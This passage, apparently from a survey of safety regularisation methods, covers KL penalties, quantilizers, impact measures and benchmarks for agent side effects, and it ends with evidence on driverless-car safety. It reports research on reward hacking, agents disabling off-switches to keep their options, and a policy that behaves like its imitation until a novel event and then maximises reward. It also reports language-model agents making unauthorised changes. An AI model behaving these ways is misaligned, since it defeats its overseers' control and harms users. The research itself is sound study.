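π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( R(y)/β )

A quantilizer cuts off low-ranked actions and raises the probability of all the others by the same factor. With a KL penalty, an answer's probability rises smoothly with its reward R(y), and there is no fixed cap on the increase. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that if the old model was equally likely to give two answers, their relative probabilities in the new model depend only on their rewards. If β is 0.1 and the rewards differ by 1, the new model gives the higher-scoring answer about 22,000 times as often as the other, even if the score is a mistake.

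KL divergence is an average of logarithms, so limiting it gives weak protection against rare catastrophes. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 has a KL divergence from the trusted policy of at most log 100, or 4.6 nats. Another policy with a divergence of 4.6 nats could raise a catastrophe rate of one in a million to about 38 per cent, while the quantilizer could raise it to at most 0.01 per cent.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are not especially rare, a policy can earn arbitrarily high reward while its KL divergence from the old model stays close to zero. Suppose the old model gives a certain worthless answer once in a billion times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at a million. A policy that gives this answer once in ten thousand times gains 100 points of average reward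 with a KL divergence of only about 0.001 nats, but is no more useful than the old model.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy-tailed errors in two open-source reward models and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. They proved that the KL penalty allows real improvement when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. But they doubt that errors are independent in practice, and conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked.

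### When the trusted policy is an imitation

If the trusted policy never takes an action, no policy with a finite KL divergence from it ever takes that action either. But the developers of a language model don't have the policy of the people they trust, only a model that learned to predict what people write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that using this model in place of the trusted policy can remove the protection.

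Suppose people never press a button, but an imitation of them presses it one time in a thousand because its training data could not rule this out. The imitation's behavior is very close to the people's. A new policy that copies the imitation exactly has zero KL divergence from the imitation but infinite KL divergence from the people.

Cohen and colleagues then consider an ideal learner that weighs every possible computer program as an explanation of what people do, and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that describes people's behaviour, there is another that behaves identically until some new event occurs and then maximises reward. The learner cannot tell the two apart using data from before the event. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the learner gives the second program at least about a millionth of the weight of the first. An agent can therefore wait for the event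 and then switch to maximising reward, with a total divergence from the learner's predictions of at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats. After the switch, the learner comes to predict the new behaviour, so continuing it adds almost no divergence.

More training data barely helps, because simple events keep happening for the first time. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly over time than any computable function that tends to infinity.

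They looked for the same effect in Mixtral, an open language model. An agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded, but it had a fixed budget for KL divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came in the first few turns, after which silence was the predictable continuation. With 10 nats, the agent did this only part of the time.

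Another language model compared the conversations and judged the teacher played by the original Mixtral better than the 20-nat agent's in 89 per cent of comparisons, and better than the 10-nat agent's in 85 per cent. With the same total budget, longer conversations had at least as large a share of silent turns, although the divergence per word was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence.

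A silent teacher is a mild failure, and the ideal learner in the proof cannot be built. The experiment also didn't test the claim that policies with near-maximal reward are generally simple. But it did show that a KL limit on a real model can allow behaviour that human teachers would hardly ever show. Quantilizers have the same weakness. If people never cause a certain disaster but a model imitating them would cause it once in ten thousand decisions, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 could cause it once in a hundred.

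Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitation of human behavior, which gives each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible explanation of the data. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, an agent that stays close to this imitation is at least as close to the people it imitates. Cohen and colleagues wrote before anyone had a practical way to build such an imitation, and they accept that staying close to people could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

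### Replacing KL with chi-squared

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) keeps the trusted policy but changes the measure of distance from it. The paper defines a policy trained on a flawed reward as reward hacking if its true reward falls below the trusted policy's. In the paper's traffic simulation, the reward was average speed. Self-driving cars raised it by blocking the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

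Their measure, the chi-squared divergence, averages the ratio π/π₀ minus 1, while KL averages the ratio's logarithm. An outcome that becomes 1,000 times as likely counts as 999 in the chi-squared average but 6.9 in the KL average. The table gives the highest catastrophe rate that each limit permits in a single decision. The chi-squared and KL limits are the largest divergences that a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can reach.

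| Limit on the new policy | Trusted rate of one in a million | Trusted rate of one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| No action more than 100 times as likely | 0.01% | 10% |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 99 | 1% | 32% |
| KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats | 38% | 75% |

Laidlaw and colleagues compare how often each policy reaches each situation, as well as what it does there. The usual penalty compares only what the policies do. In their insulin simulation, the reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked close to the trusted one under the usual penalty, but over time its patients' blood sugar moved far outside the healthy range.

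If r is the correlation between the flawed and the true reward under the trusted policy, they proved that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( measured gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) )

Each gain is relative to the trusted policy and expressed in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. If r is 0.8 and the measured gain and chi-squared divergence are both 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the divergence is 4 instead, the lower bound falls to −0.25, so the formula no longer guarantees an improvement.

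On the insulin task, the trusted policy scored about −72,600 in true reward, and a policy trained without a penalty scored about −599,000. Training with the usual KL penalty gave −73,400, and training with a chi-squared penalty on situations and actions together gave −47,600. For a language model, where the two ways of comparing policies coincide, the chi-squared penalty gave 16.94, the KL penalty 16.81 and the original model 16.37. These figures use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a developer couldn't identify without measuring the true reward. For the same reason, nobody can calculate r exactly.

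### Work since 2025

Newer experiments show that a KL penalty can work well against a known exploit. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), even a small penalty kept reward hacking at or below 0.7 per cent, compared with 42 to 55 per cent without one, and larger penalties mainly reduced accuracy. Other researchers have improved the reward to reduce the need for a penalty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained a reward model to score cautiously, and found that language models then did better without the KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steered training towards regions where the reward is more accurate, and outperformed a KL penalty in a range of experiments. Resetting the reference model during training also made rewards more accurate, but the penalty then no longer limits the distance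 from the original model.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) addresses the case where a developer has several models and doesn't know which to trust. Its algorithm draws an answer from one of the models at random and calculates how likely each model was to give it. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest likelihoods divided by the average of all the likelihoods. If it accepts nothing after R attempts, it gives no answer. The risk of a harmful answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.

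For example, suppose one of three models gives a sabotaged program 10 per cent of the time and the other two give it one time in a million. With s at 2 and R at 10, the user receives it at most one time in 100,000. The method doesn't help if all the models share a flaw, and Kalai and colleagues note that some jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) work on many models. Safe models may also phrase their answers so differently that the algorithm rarely accepts one. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), adds a way to identify models that are unsafe for a particular task and proves that the risk stays within a controllable threshold.

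A user who wants risk below a certain level still has to translate that level into a q, a β or a KL budget, usually by trial and error. Prinster and colleagues automate this translation for caps like the quantilizer's. Their guarantee covers the average over the situations the agent meets, so the risk in a particular situation can be higher. If the mix of situations changes, the user may have to recalibrate the cap.

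## What an agent's side effects are measured against

Quantilizers and KL penalties compare an agent's choices with those of a trusted policy. An impact measure instead compares the state of the world after the agent acts with another state, such as the one that would have come about without the agent. Researchers developed impact measures for cases where a designer can describe the task but can't list everything the agent should leave alone. For example, a robot carrying a box across a room should not break a vase on the way, and a program that removes a computer virus should not delete other files.

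Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form. At each step the agent receives

reward − β · d(s; s′)

Here s is the actual state of the world, s′ is the baseline state, the deviation measure d gives the distance between them, and β sets the weight of the penalty. If an agent loses 1 point by taking a detour around a vase and would get a 5-point penalty for breaking it, the agent takes the detour. If an omelette is worth 50 points and breaking the eggs also adds a 5-point penalty, the agent makes the omelette. A rule that the agent must always be able to restore the starting state would forbid omelettes, however much people wanted them.

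### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. It works badly when something other than the agent changes the world. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent only has to walk to a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly without touching the dish. But once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to stop this, a behaviour called interference.

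Using inaction from the start as the baseline removes this incentive. This baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never done anything. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to prevent it.

When the task is to prevent something, the penalty can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. Suppose a vase is moving along the belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. In the baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. If the penalty is 1 point a step and 15 steps remain, the agent loses 15 points by leaving the vase safe. It can avoid most of that penalty by putting the vase back on the belt to break, and it keeps the 50 points. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

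*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares the effects of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if it had done nothing instead. The agent is penalized once for each change, at the time it makes the change, and gains nothing by undoing it later. The baseline moves as the agent acts, so damage already done becomes part of the baseline for the next action.

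Delayed damage can therefore escape the penalty. If an agent drops a vase from a tower, the vase will break whether or not the agent does anything more, so the breakage itself adds no penalty. The usual remedy is to simulate the future twice, once with the latest action followed by inaction and once with inaction throughout, and to penalize the agent immediately for any difference.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a case where this remedy fails. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation predicts the breakage, so the agent receives a penalty as soon as it opens the door. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent then closes the door, so it has no reason to close it. If the baseline is instead inaction from the start, the door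 stays shut and the vase survives in the baseline, so the agent has a reason to close the door behind it.

Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both undo something the agent did. People want the agent to close the door, because opening it was only a means to reach the shop, but object to it putting the vase back, because saving the vase was the point of the task. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) add that the age of a change matters. They think some incentive to undo recent changes is desirable, but reversing an old one could do severe harm, because people may have made decisions that depend on it.

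### Measuring the distance between two states

One possible deviation measure is how hard it would be to get from the current state back to the baseline. Its weakness is that every irreversible action gets the maximum penalty, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which counts how many states have become harder to reach:

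d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

The sum runs over all states x, and |S| is the number of states. R(s; x) is γⁿ if the agent needs n steps to get from s to x, and 0 if it can't get there. Suppose γ is 0.99 and a state is 10 steps from the baseline. An action that lengthens the trip to 20 steps adds about 0.09 to the sum, and an action that makes the trip impossible adds about 0.90.

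Turner and colleagues use goals where relative reachability uses states. In their method, attainable utility preservation, the designer supplies a set of extra reward functions, which can be random. The agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the most reward of type i that it could still collect after taking action a in state s. With ∅ standing for doing nothing, the penalty is

λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

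Breaking a vase affects every goal that involves the vase, and one of these may be the goal the designer forgot to write down. In Turner and colleagues' tests, as few as five random reward functions were enough. The division gives the weight λ a natural scale. If finishing the task ends the episode, the agent can no longer pursue any of its other goals, so the fraction equals 1. A task worth 1 point then yields 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1, so the agent never finishes.

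Relative reachability penalises only lost options, while attainable utility preservation also penalises gained ones. Turner and colleagues chose to penalise both because an agent that people are about to shut down can preserve its options by disabling its off-switch, and a measure that counts only losses would not penalise this.

Penalizing beneficial side effects discourages improvements that nobody asked for. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of an AI system running a chemical plant that finds a free way to capture carbon dioxide. If the penalty were based on the mass of waste released, the system might also choose a process that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of oxygen. Making the penalty stronger or weaker doesn't help, because the plant either shuts down or may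 still release toxic waste.

Both measures also count only the agent's own options. Naiff and Goel point out that a powerful agent could change the world drastically and still be able to reach its goals. An agent penalized for gaining power could also build a second agent that isn't penalized.

### Results in small simulated worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baseline and deviation measure in small grid worlds, scoring the desired behaviour 1 and the undesired behaviour 0. In the sushi restaurant, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 when the baseline was the starting state and close to 1 when it was either form of inaction. With the vase on the belt, most combinations that used inaction from the start as the baseline scored 0, while all those that used stepwise inaction did well.

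One version of relative reachability passed both tests when the baseline was inaction from the start. It penalizes the agent only for states that have become permanently unreachable. The agent can always put the vase back on the belt, so taking it off isn't penalized and leaves no penalty to offset. In another test, however, an agent using this version disabled its off-switch.

Like Laidlaw and colleagues, Krakovna and colleagues chose the penalty weight that gave the best true result, so the scores show how each combination performs when well tuned.

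Turner and colleagues ran five tests on agents that could perfectly predict the consequences of their actions. The agents had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person and disabling an off-switch. They also had to keep a rescued vase safe and let a pallet reach the person it was moving towards.

| Penalty | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
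| Attainable utility, starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Attainable utility, inaction from the start | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The same, charging only for losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction from the start | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The stepwise version passed all five tests, but none of them resembles the open-door case. A version that learned by trial and error, without a model for predicting delayed effects, failed the off-switch test.

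### Preserving future tasks

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues reason that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. They therefore give the agent extra reward for still being able to reach randomly chosen goals after the current task.

On its own, this reward encourages interference. If a person is eating, any later task that needs the food will soon be impossible, so the agent takes the food away. To prevent this, the method imagines a copy of the agent that has done nothing so far, and credits a goal only once both could have reached it. In a world without randomness, the credit is

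γ^max(n, n′)

where n is the number of steps the agent would need and n′ the number its copy would need. If the copy could never reach a goal, because the person has finished the food, the credit is zero whatever the agent does. Krakovna and colleagues proved that in such a world the agent, if it had no task, could never earn more of this reward by departing from the baseline policy.

Randomness complicates the comparison. Suppose a visitor knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent should not interfere when the visitor is going to knock it over, and should not break the vase the other nine times. To do this, the agent would have to know what the visitor was going to do each time, and Krakovna and colleagues don't see how it could know that outside a simulation.

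In the experiments, an agent that calculated the future-task reward exactly always took the sushi unless the reward included the baseline, in which case it never did. A neural network that approximated the reward interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it. In the hardest puzzle, the network still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three without the future-task reward.

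The method measures side effects against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start, so that the agent closes the door. To stop it from putting the vase back on the belt, Krakovna and colleagues would reward it for every step on which the vase is intact, not just for lifting it off. Lindner and colleagues object that this continuing reward may be large enough for the agent to ignore new side effects. The reward also gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off, and many tasks have no clear moment of completion. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal model of the task, so that the agent may undo the task's by-products but not the consequences of reaching the goal.

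### SafeLife

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a harder test from Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns. Nearby green patterns are fragile and earn it nothing. Some levels also contain "spawners", which produce yellow cells at random. Wainwright and Eckersley measure side effects by comparing the final patterns with those that would have formed if the agent had never acted. They advise against training on this measure, because an agent could learn to pass the test without learning to avoid side effects in general.

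During training, agents received a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. On levels where only the agent caused changes, this helped somewhat. In the pattern-creation task, a penalty weight of 1 reduced damage to green cells from 35 to 21 per cent of the maximum, but it also reduced the share of the task completed from 48 to 42 per cent. The next table shows results for the removal task on levels with spawners.

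| Penalty weight | Task completed | Damage to green patterns | Change to yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 28% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 23% | 91% |
| 1.0 | 29% | 10% | 87% |
| 1.5 | 1% | 1% | 11% |

Yellow patterns vary by about 10 per cent even if the agent leaves them alone. With a weight of 0.5, the agent wiped out nearly all of them, because every new yellow cell counted as a departure from the starting state. This is the sushi problem on a larger scale. With a weight of 1.5, the agent did almost nothing.

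*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) compared this kind of starting-state penalty with attainable utility preservation, which uses stepwise inaction as its baseline. Attainable utility preservation needed only one extra reward function, which a neural network derived from random exploration. On the task with spawners, it earned 111 per cent of the reward and caused 39 per cent of the side effects of an agent without a penalty. The agent with the starting-state penalty wandered about and usually earned nothing.

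The best baseline depends on how much the environment changes on its own. On removal levels without spawners, the starting-state penalty avoided far more damage than attainable utility preservation, which cut side effects by only a quarter. In a creation task without spawners but with many green cells, the starting-state penalty also caused less damage, although it earned less reward. When nothing changes by itself, the starting state and the state after inaction are nearly the same, so the simple penalty measures almost the same thing as the test.

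### When doing nothing is dangerous

Doing nothing is usually harmless in these simulations, but a car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing. Wainwright and Eckersley warn that an agent using the stepwise baseline might decide that taking its hands off the wheel is the least disruptive option. Krakovna and colleagues point out that such an agent would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the baseline is a crashed car. Lindner and colleagues observe that a baseline of inaction from the start has the same flaw if the agent takes over a car that is already moving.

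Suppose an undamaged car could still reach 100 situations, a car with coffee on its seats 90 of these, and a wreck only 10 of those 90. If the wreck is the baseline, relative reachability gives no penalty for the spill, because the stained car can still reach every situation the wreck can. A measure that also counts gains gives a penalty of 0.9 for the clean car and 0.8 for the stained one, so spilling the coffee lowers the agent's penalty. If the baseline were an undamaged car, either measure would give a penalty of 0.1 for the spill and none for keeping the car clean.

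Krakovna and colleagues defend the inaction baseline by arguing that it is meant to represent what happens by default, not a safe course of action. Bad outcomes that would have happened anyway are not the agent's side effects, and penalizing the agent for them would again encourage it to interfere. This is convincing when the agent is a bystander. A robot cleaning a room does not cause the damage when a shelf there collapses on its own. But a driver who lets go of the wheel does cause the crash, because the passengers were relying on the driver to steer. Whether inaction counts as causing harm depends on what people have entrusted to the agent, which a description of the physical scene doesn't include.

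A natural fix is to replace inaction with a sensible default. For the car, Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road, but they note that it is hard to define such defaults in a way that works for every task. Following the road would not apply to a robot surgeon or an insulin pump.

Following the road isn't a sufficient default even for a car. If a child is standing in the lane, a car that only follows the road hits the child, and the agent again receives no penalty for doing the same. The default must therefore also brake for pedestrians, give way at junctions and slow down on ice. By then the designer has written a competent driver, which could serve directly as the trusted policy in one of the earlier methods. Lindner and colleagues consider having experts design a safe baseline policy, but say that this can be slow and isn't always feasible. They conclude that impact penalties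 can't be used for tasks that need continuous control until this problem is solved.

### Impact budgets and forbidden states

A designer could replace the penalty with a fixed budget ε for the total deviation:

d(s; s′) ≤ ε

A designer can limit an agent's impact with a penalty, which subtracts points for each unit of impact, or with a budget, which sets a maximum. Suppose one plan earns 10 points with an impact of 5, and another earns 6 points with an impact of 2. With a penalty of 2 points per unit of impact, the first plan nets 0 and the second nets 2, so the agent chooses the second. A budget of 3 gives the same result. If the task becomes ten times as valuable, the first plan nets 90 and the second nets 56, so the agent with the penalty switches to the first plan, while the budget still rules that plan out.

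Lindner and colleagues note that a penalty weight implies a constraint of this kind, so a designer who picks a weight also sets a limit, perhaps without knowing what it is. The usual advice is to start with a heavy penalty and reduce it until the agent does something useful, but Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range may be so narrow that one reduction takes the agent straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. Naiff and Goel add that people may not notice when they have left the safe range, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that people don't. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues got good results with a final weight of 0.1, but at weights above 0.5 the agent eventually stopped moving.

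An impact budget is a relative standard even though ε is a fixed number, because ε is the margin by which the outcome may differ from a baseline. A bad baseline therefore undermines it in the same way. If the baseline is a wreck, spilling the coffee uses none of the budget under relative reachability. With a stepwise baseline, limiting the impact of each step doesn't limit the total over many steps.

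A list of states that the agent must never enter needs no baseline and is a true absolute standard, like the cost limits in constrained reinforcement learning. But someone has to write the list, which impact measures were supposed to make unnecessary. The list can also bring back interference. If it includes every state with a broken vase, the agent has to stop visitors from breaking one. Limiting the list to breakages that the agent causes requires a baseline, because someone has to work out what would have happened without the agent.

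Forbidden states therefore suit outcomes that people want the agent to prevent no matter who causes them, such as a reactor overheating.

### Side effects of language-model agents

Language models that use software tools can also do more than the user asked. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tested 11 frontier models in 2026 on 201 simulated office tasks. The benchmark checks whether the agent changed anything beyond what the user had authorised, rather than comparing the outcome with inaction.

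The agents committed violations in 15.2 per cent of all runs, and in 12.8 per cent of the runs in which they achieved the user's goal. A test of task success alone would have passed the successful runs despite their violations. The violation rate was highest when the task was ambiguous, but it still averaged 8.4 per cent in unambiguous tasks that contained some other trap.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) judges agents by whether they reach a single correct end state. Across 16 models, pass rates were 38.2 percentage points lower on tasks with hazards in the surroundings than on the same tasks without them. Both benchmarks apply fixed criteria, which is practical because their designers built the simulated worlds and could specify what should change in each task.

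In a real office, colleagues edit files and send messages while the agent works. Software logs can show which changes the agent made, so an evaluator can often check them against the user's permissions without estimating what would have happened without the agent. Logs are less help with indirect effects. If an agent sends an unauthorised email and a colleague then cancels a meeting, the log records the email, but the evaluator still has to judge whether the colleague would have cancelled anyway.

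## Approving a machine because it is safer than a human

Regulators of driverless cars usually ask whether the car is at least as safe as a human driver, because nobody can specify every correct manoeuvre in city traffic the way the designers of a simulated office can specify every change an agent should make. Police forces and insurers have recorded human crashes for decades, so there is far more data for this baseline than for most.

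The positive risk balance mentioned earlier is the slightly stricter requirement that the car be safer than a human driver. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) cite an ethics commission's 2017 report to Germany's transport ministry for this idea. The usual measure is deaths per mile, though Koopman and Wagner would also count injuries and perhaps property damage. The requirement doesn't specify which human drivers to compare with, or on which roads.

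### The human driver in the law

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves but can ask a driver to take over. EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers vehicles that need no driver under set conditions. In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) found that neither regulation defines safety or risk. But both call a risk unreasonable if it is higher than with a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle".

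A careful driver is better than average, since the average includes drunk and distracted people. Nobody keeps crash statistics for careful drivers alone, so the UN regulation includes a mathematical model of one, which Japan proposed. Cieslik and colleagues explain that the model separates accidents that such a driver could foresee and prevent from those the driver could not. A tester can apply it to a single situation, such as another car cutting in, without crash statistics.

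The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles under which automated vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. When Nolte and colleagues reviewed the Act in 2025, they knew of no detailed regulations under it.

Germany's 2022 regulation contains three incompatible standards. The first forbids vehicles from endangering life and limb, which is an absolute standard of zero risk. The second allows no significant danger beyond the general risk typical of local traffic. The third requires evidence that the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would meet only the second. Nolte and colleagues point out that the first, taken literally, would ban driverless cars.

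Manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles, so the best-known comparisons with human drivers use crashes that happened after the cars began carrying passengers.

### Which human

Suppose human drivers average 4 crashes per million miles. Drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers drive a tenth of the miles and crash 22 times per million, while everyone else crashes twice per million. A machine that crashes 3 times per million miles is 25 per cent safer than the average driver but 50 per cent more dangerous than a sober, attentive one. If the best drivers crash once per million miles, the machine is three times as dangerous as they are.

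The machine's effect on the number of crashes depends on whose trips it replaces. It prevents 19 crashes for every million miles it takes over from impaired drivers but adds one for every million it takes over from attentive drivers.

Real data show a smaller effect of the same kind. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo, a robotaxi company. Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the newest cars, which have modern driver-assistance features. These figures imply that drivers of the newest cars have about a fifth fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Waymo's cars would meet either standard, but a machine only 10 per cent safer than the average driver would fail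 if compared with drivers of the newest cars.

Waymo has also compared its system with a model of an unimpaired driver who always watches the hazard. It doesn't use that driver as the baseline for its crash rates, because nobody records how many miles such people drive. It also argues that a comparison with all drivers shows how its cars change the present situation. That is a good reason for using all drivers to judge whether robotaxis reduce crashes, but under the UK Act, the comparison is with careful drivers.

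### How much driving a claim needs

Suppose a car causes deaths at a true rate of λ per mile, and the deaths are independent. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is e^(−λn), which falls to 5 per cent when λn is about 3. After n miles without a death, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is therefore

λ ≤ 3/n

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in 2016. US traffic crashes were killing about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven, so a driverless car would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. The next table extends the calculation to stricter claims and to a record with one death.

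| Claim about the death rate | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|
| No higher than the human rate | 275 million | 435 million |
| At most half the human rate | 550 million | 870 million |
| At most a fifth of the human rate | 1.4 billion | 2.2 billion |

A safe car can easily fail this test, which requires 275 million miles without a death. A car exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5 per cent chance of passing. The chance is 22 per cent for a car with half the human death rate and 74 per cent for one with a tenth of it.

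The requirement also becomes easier to meet when people drive worse. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a US fatality rate of 1.34 per 100 million miles in 2022, which lowers the distance needed to demonstrate parity with human drivers from 275 million to about 224 million miles.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so it takes less driving to compare a machine with humans on injuries. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in its operating areas is 0.23 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. Driving 13 million miles without such a crash could show that a self-driving car was no worse than that. This is why most of the published evidence concerns injuries, although positive risk balance usually refers to deaths.

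### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports the company's finding that they had 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo (2026) estimates that its cars avoided 841 injury crashes.

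| Outcome | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.91 | 0.71 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.68 | 0.30 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the vehicle being counted | 1.11 | 0.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.23 | 0.01 | −94% |

The last row is based on about 3 crashes, compared with about 50 expected from the human benchmark. A count of 3 is consistent with an expected number from 0.6 to 8.8, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction is about 83 to 99 per cent. For injuries of any severity, with about 156 crashes, the interval is roughly 79 to 85 per cent. Neither interval includes uncertainty in the human benchmark.

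The 271 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but they don't by themselves show that Waymo's cars match human drivers on deaths. Kalra and Paddock's figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo's table combines deaths with serious injuries. The national death rate also includes freeways, which Waymo's benchmark leaves out.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers took the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government and removed duplicates, incidents on private property and incidents that weren't really crashes. They then read the remaining 736 descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. From 2021 to 2024, driverless Waymo cars had 64 crashes that met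 or might have met that test in about 50 million miles.

| Type of crash | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| With a non-fatal injury | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Hitting the car in front | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Being hit from behind | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Hitting or being hit by a pedestrian | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| Hitting or being hit by a cyclist | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

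Waymo's overall rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes, but this is weak evidence about deaths. Human drivers in those areas were involved in fatal crashes about 2.2 times per 100 million miles, so an equally dangerous fleet would have had about a one in three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

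Waymo's cars were probably hit from behind less often than human drivers were, so the data give little support to the common suspicion that robotaxis avoid hitting others but brake so oddly that others hit them. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared crash types across all the companies that file federal reports, a method that doesn't require mileage data. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, while human drivers struck and were struck equally often. Jang also found that driverless cars were no more likely than human-driven ones to be stationary when a rear-end collision happened.

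Only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to compare its cars' crash rate with that of human drivers, so these results don't show how other companies' cars compare. Teoh and colleagues also warn that driverless cars aren't necessarily safe just because they crash less often than humans do, since impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers raise the human crash rate.

### Which crashes

If Teoh and colleagues had counted every driverless Waymo crash on public roads in their sample, including scrapes, the total would have been 372 instead of 64. That is about 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83 per cent more than the human rate of 4.06. The comparison would then favour human drivers instead of Waymo, because Waymo had to report any contact with its cars, while people often don't report minor crashes. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), about half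 of all human crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported.

Waymo handles this difference in crash reporting by focusing on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags. For injuries, it scales up the police figures for human drivers, assuming that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, although the true share may vary between cities. It doesn't adjust the figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are. But if Waymo can't obtain the police report on a possibly serious crash of its own in time, it marks the severity as unknown, so its count of its own serious crashes may be too low.

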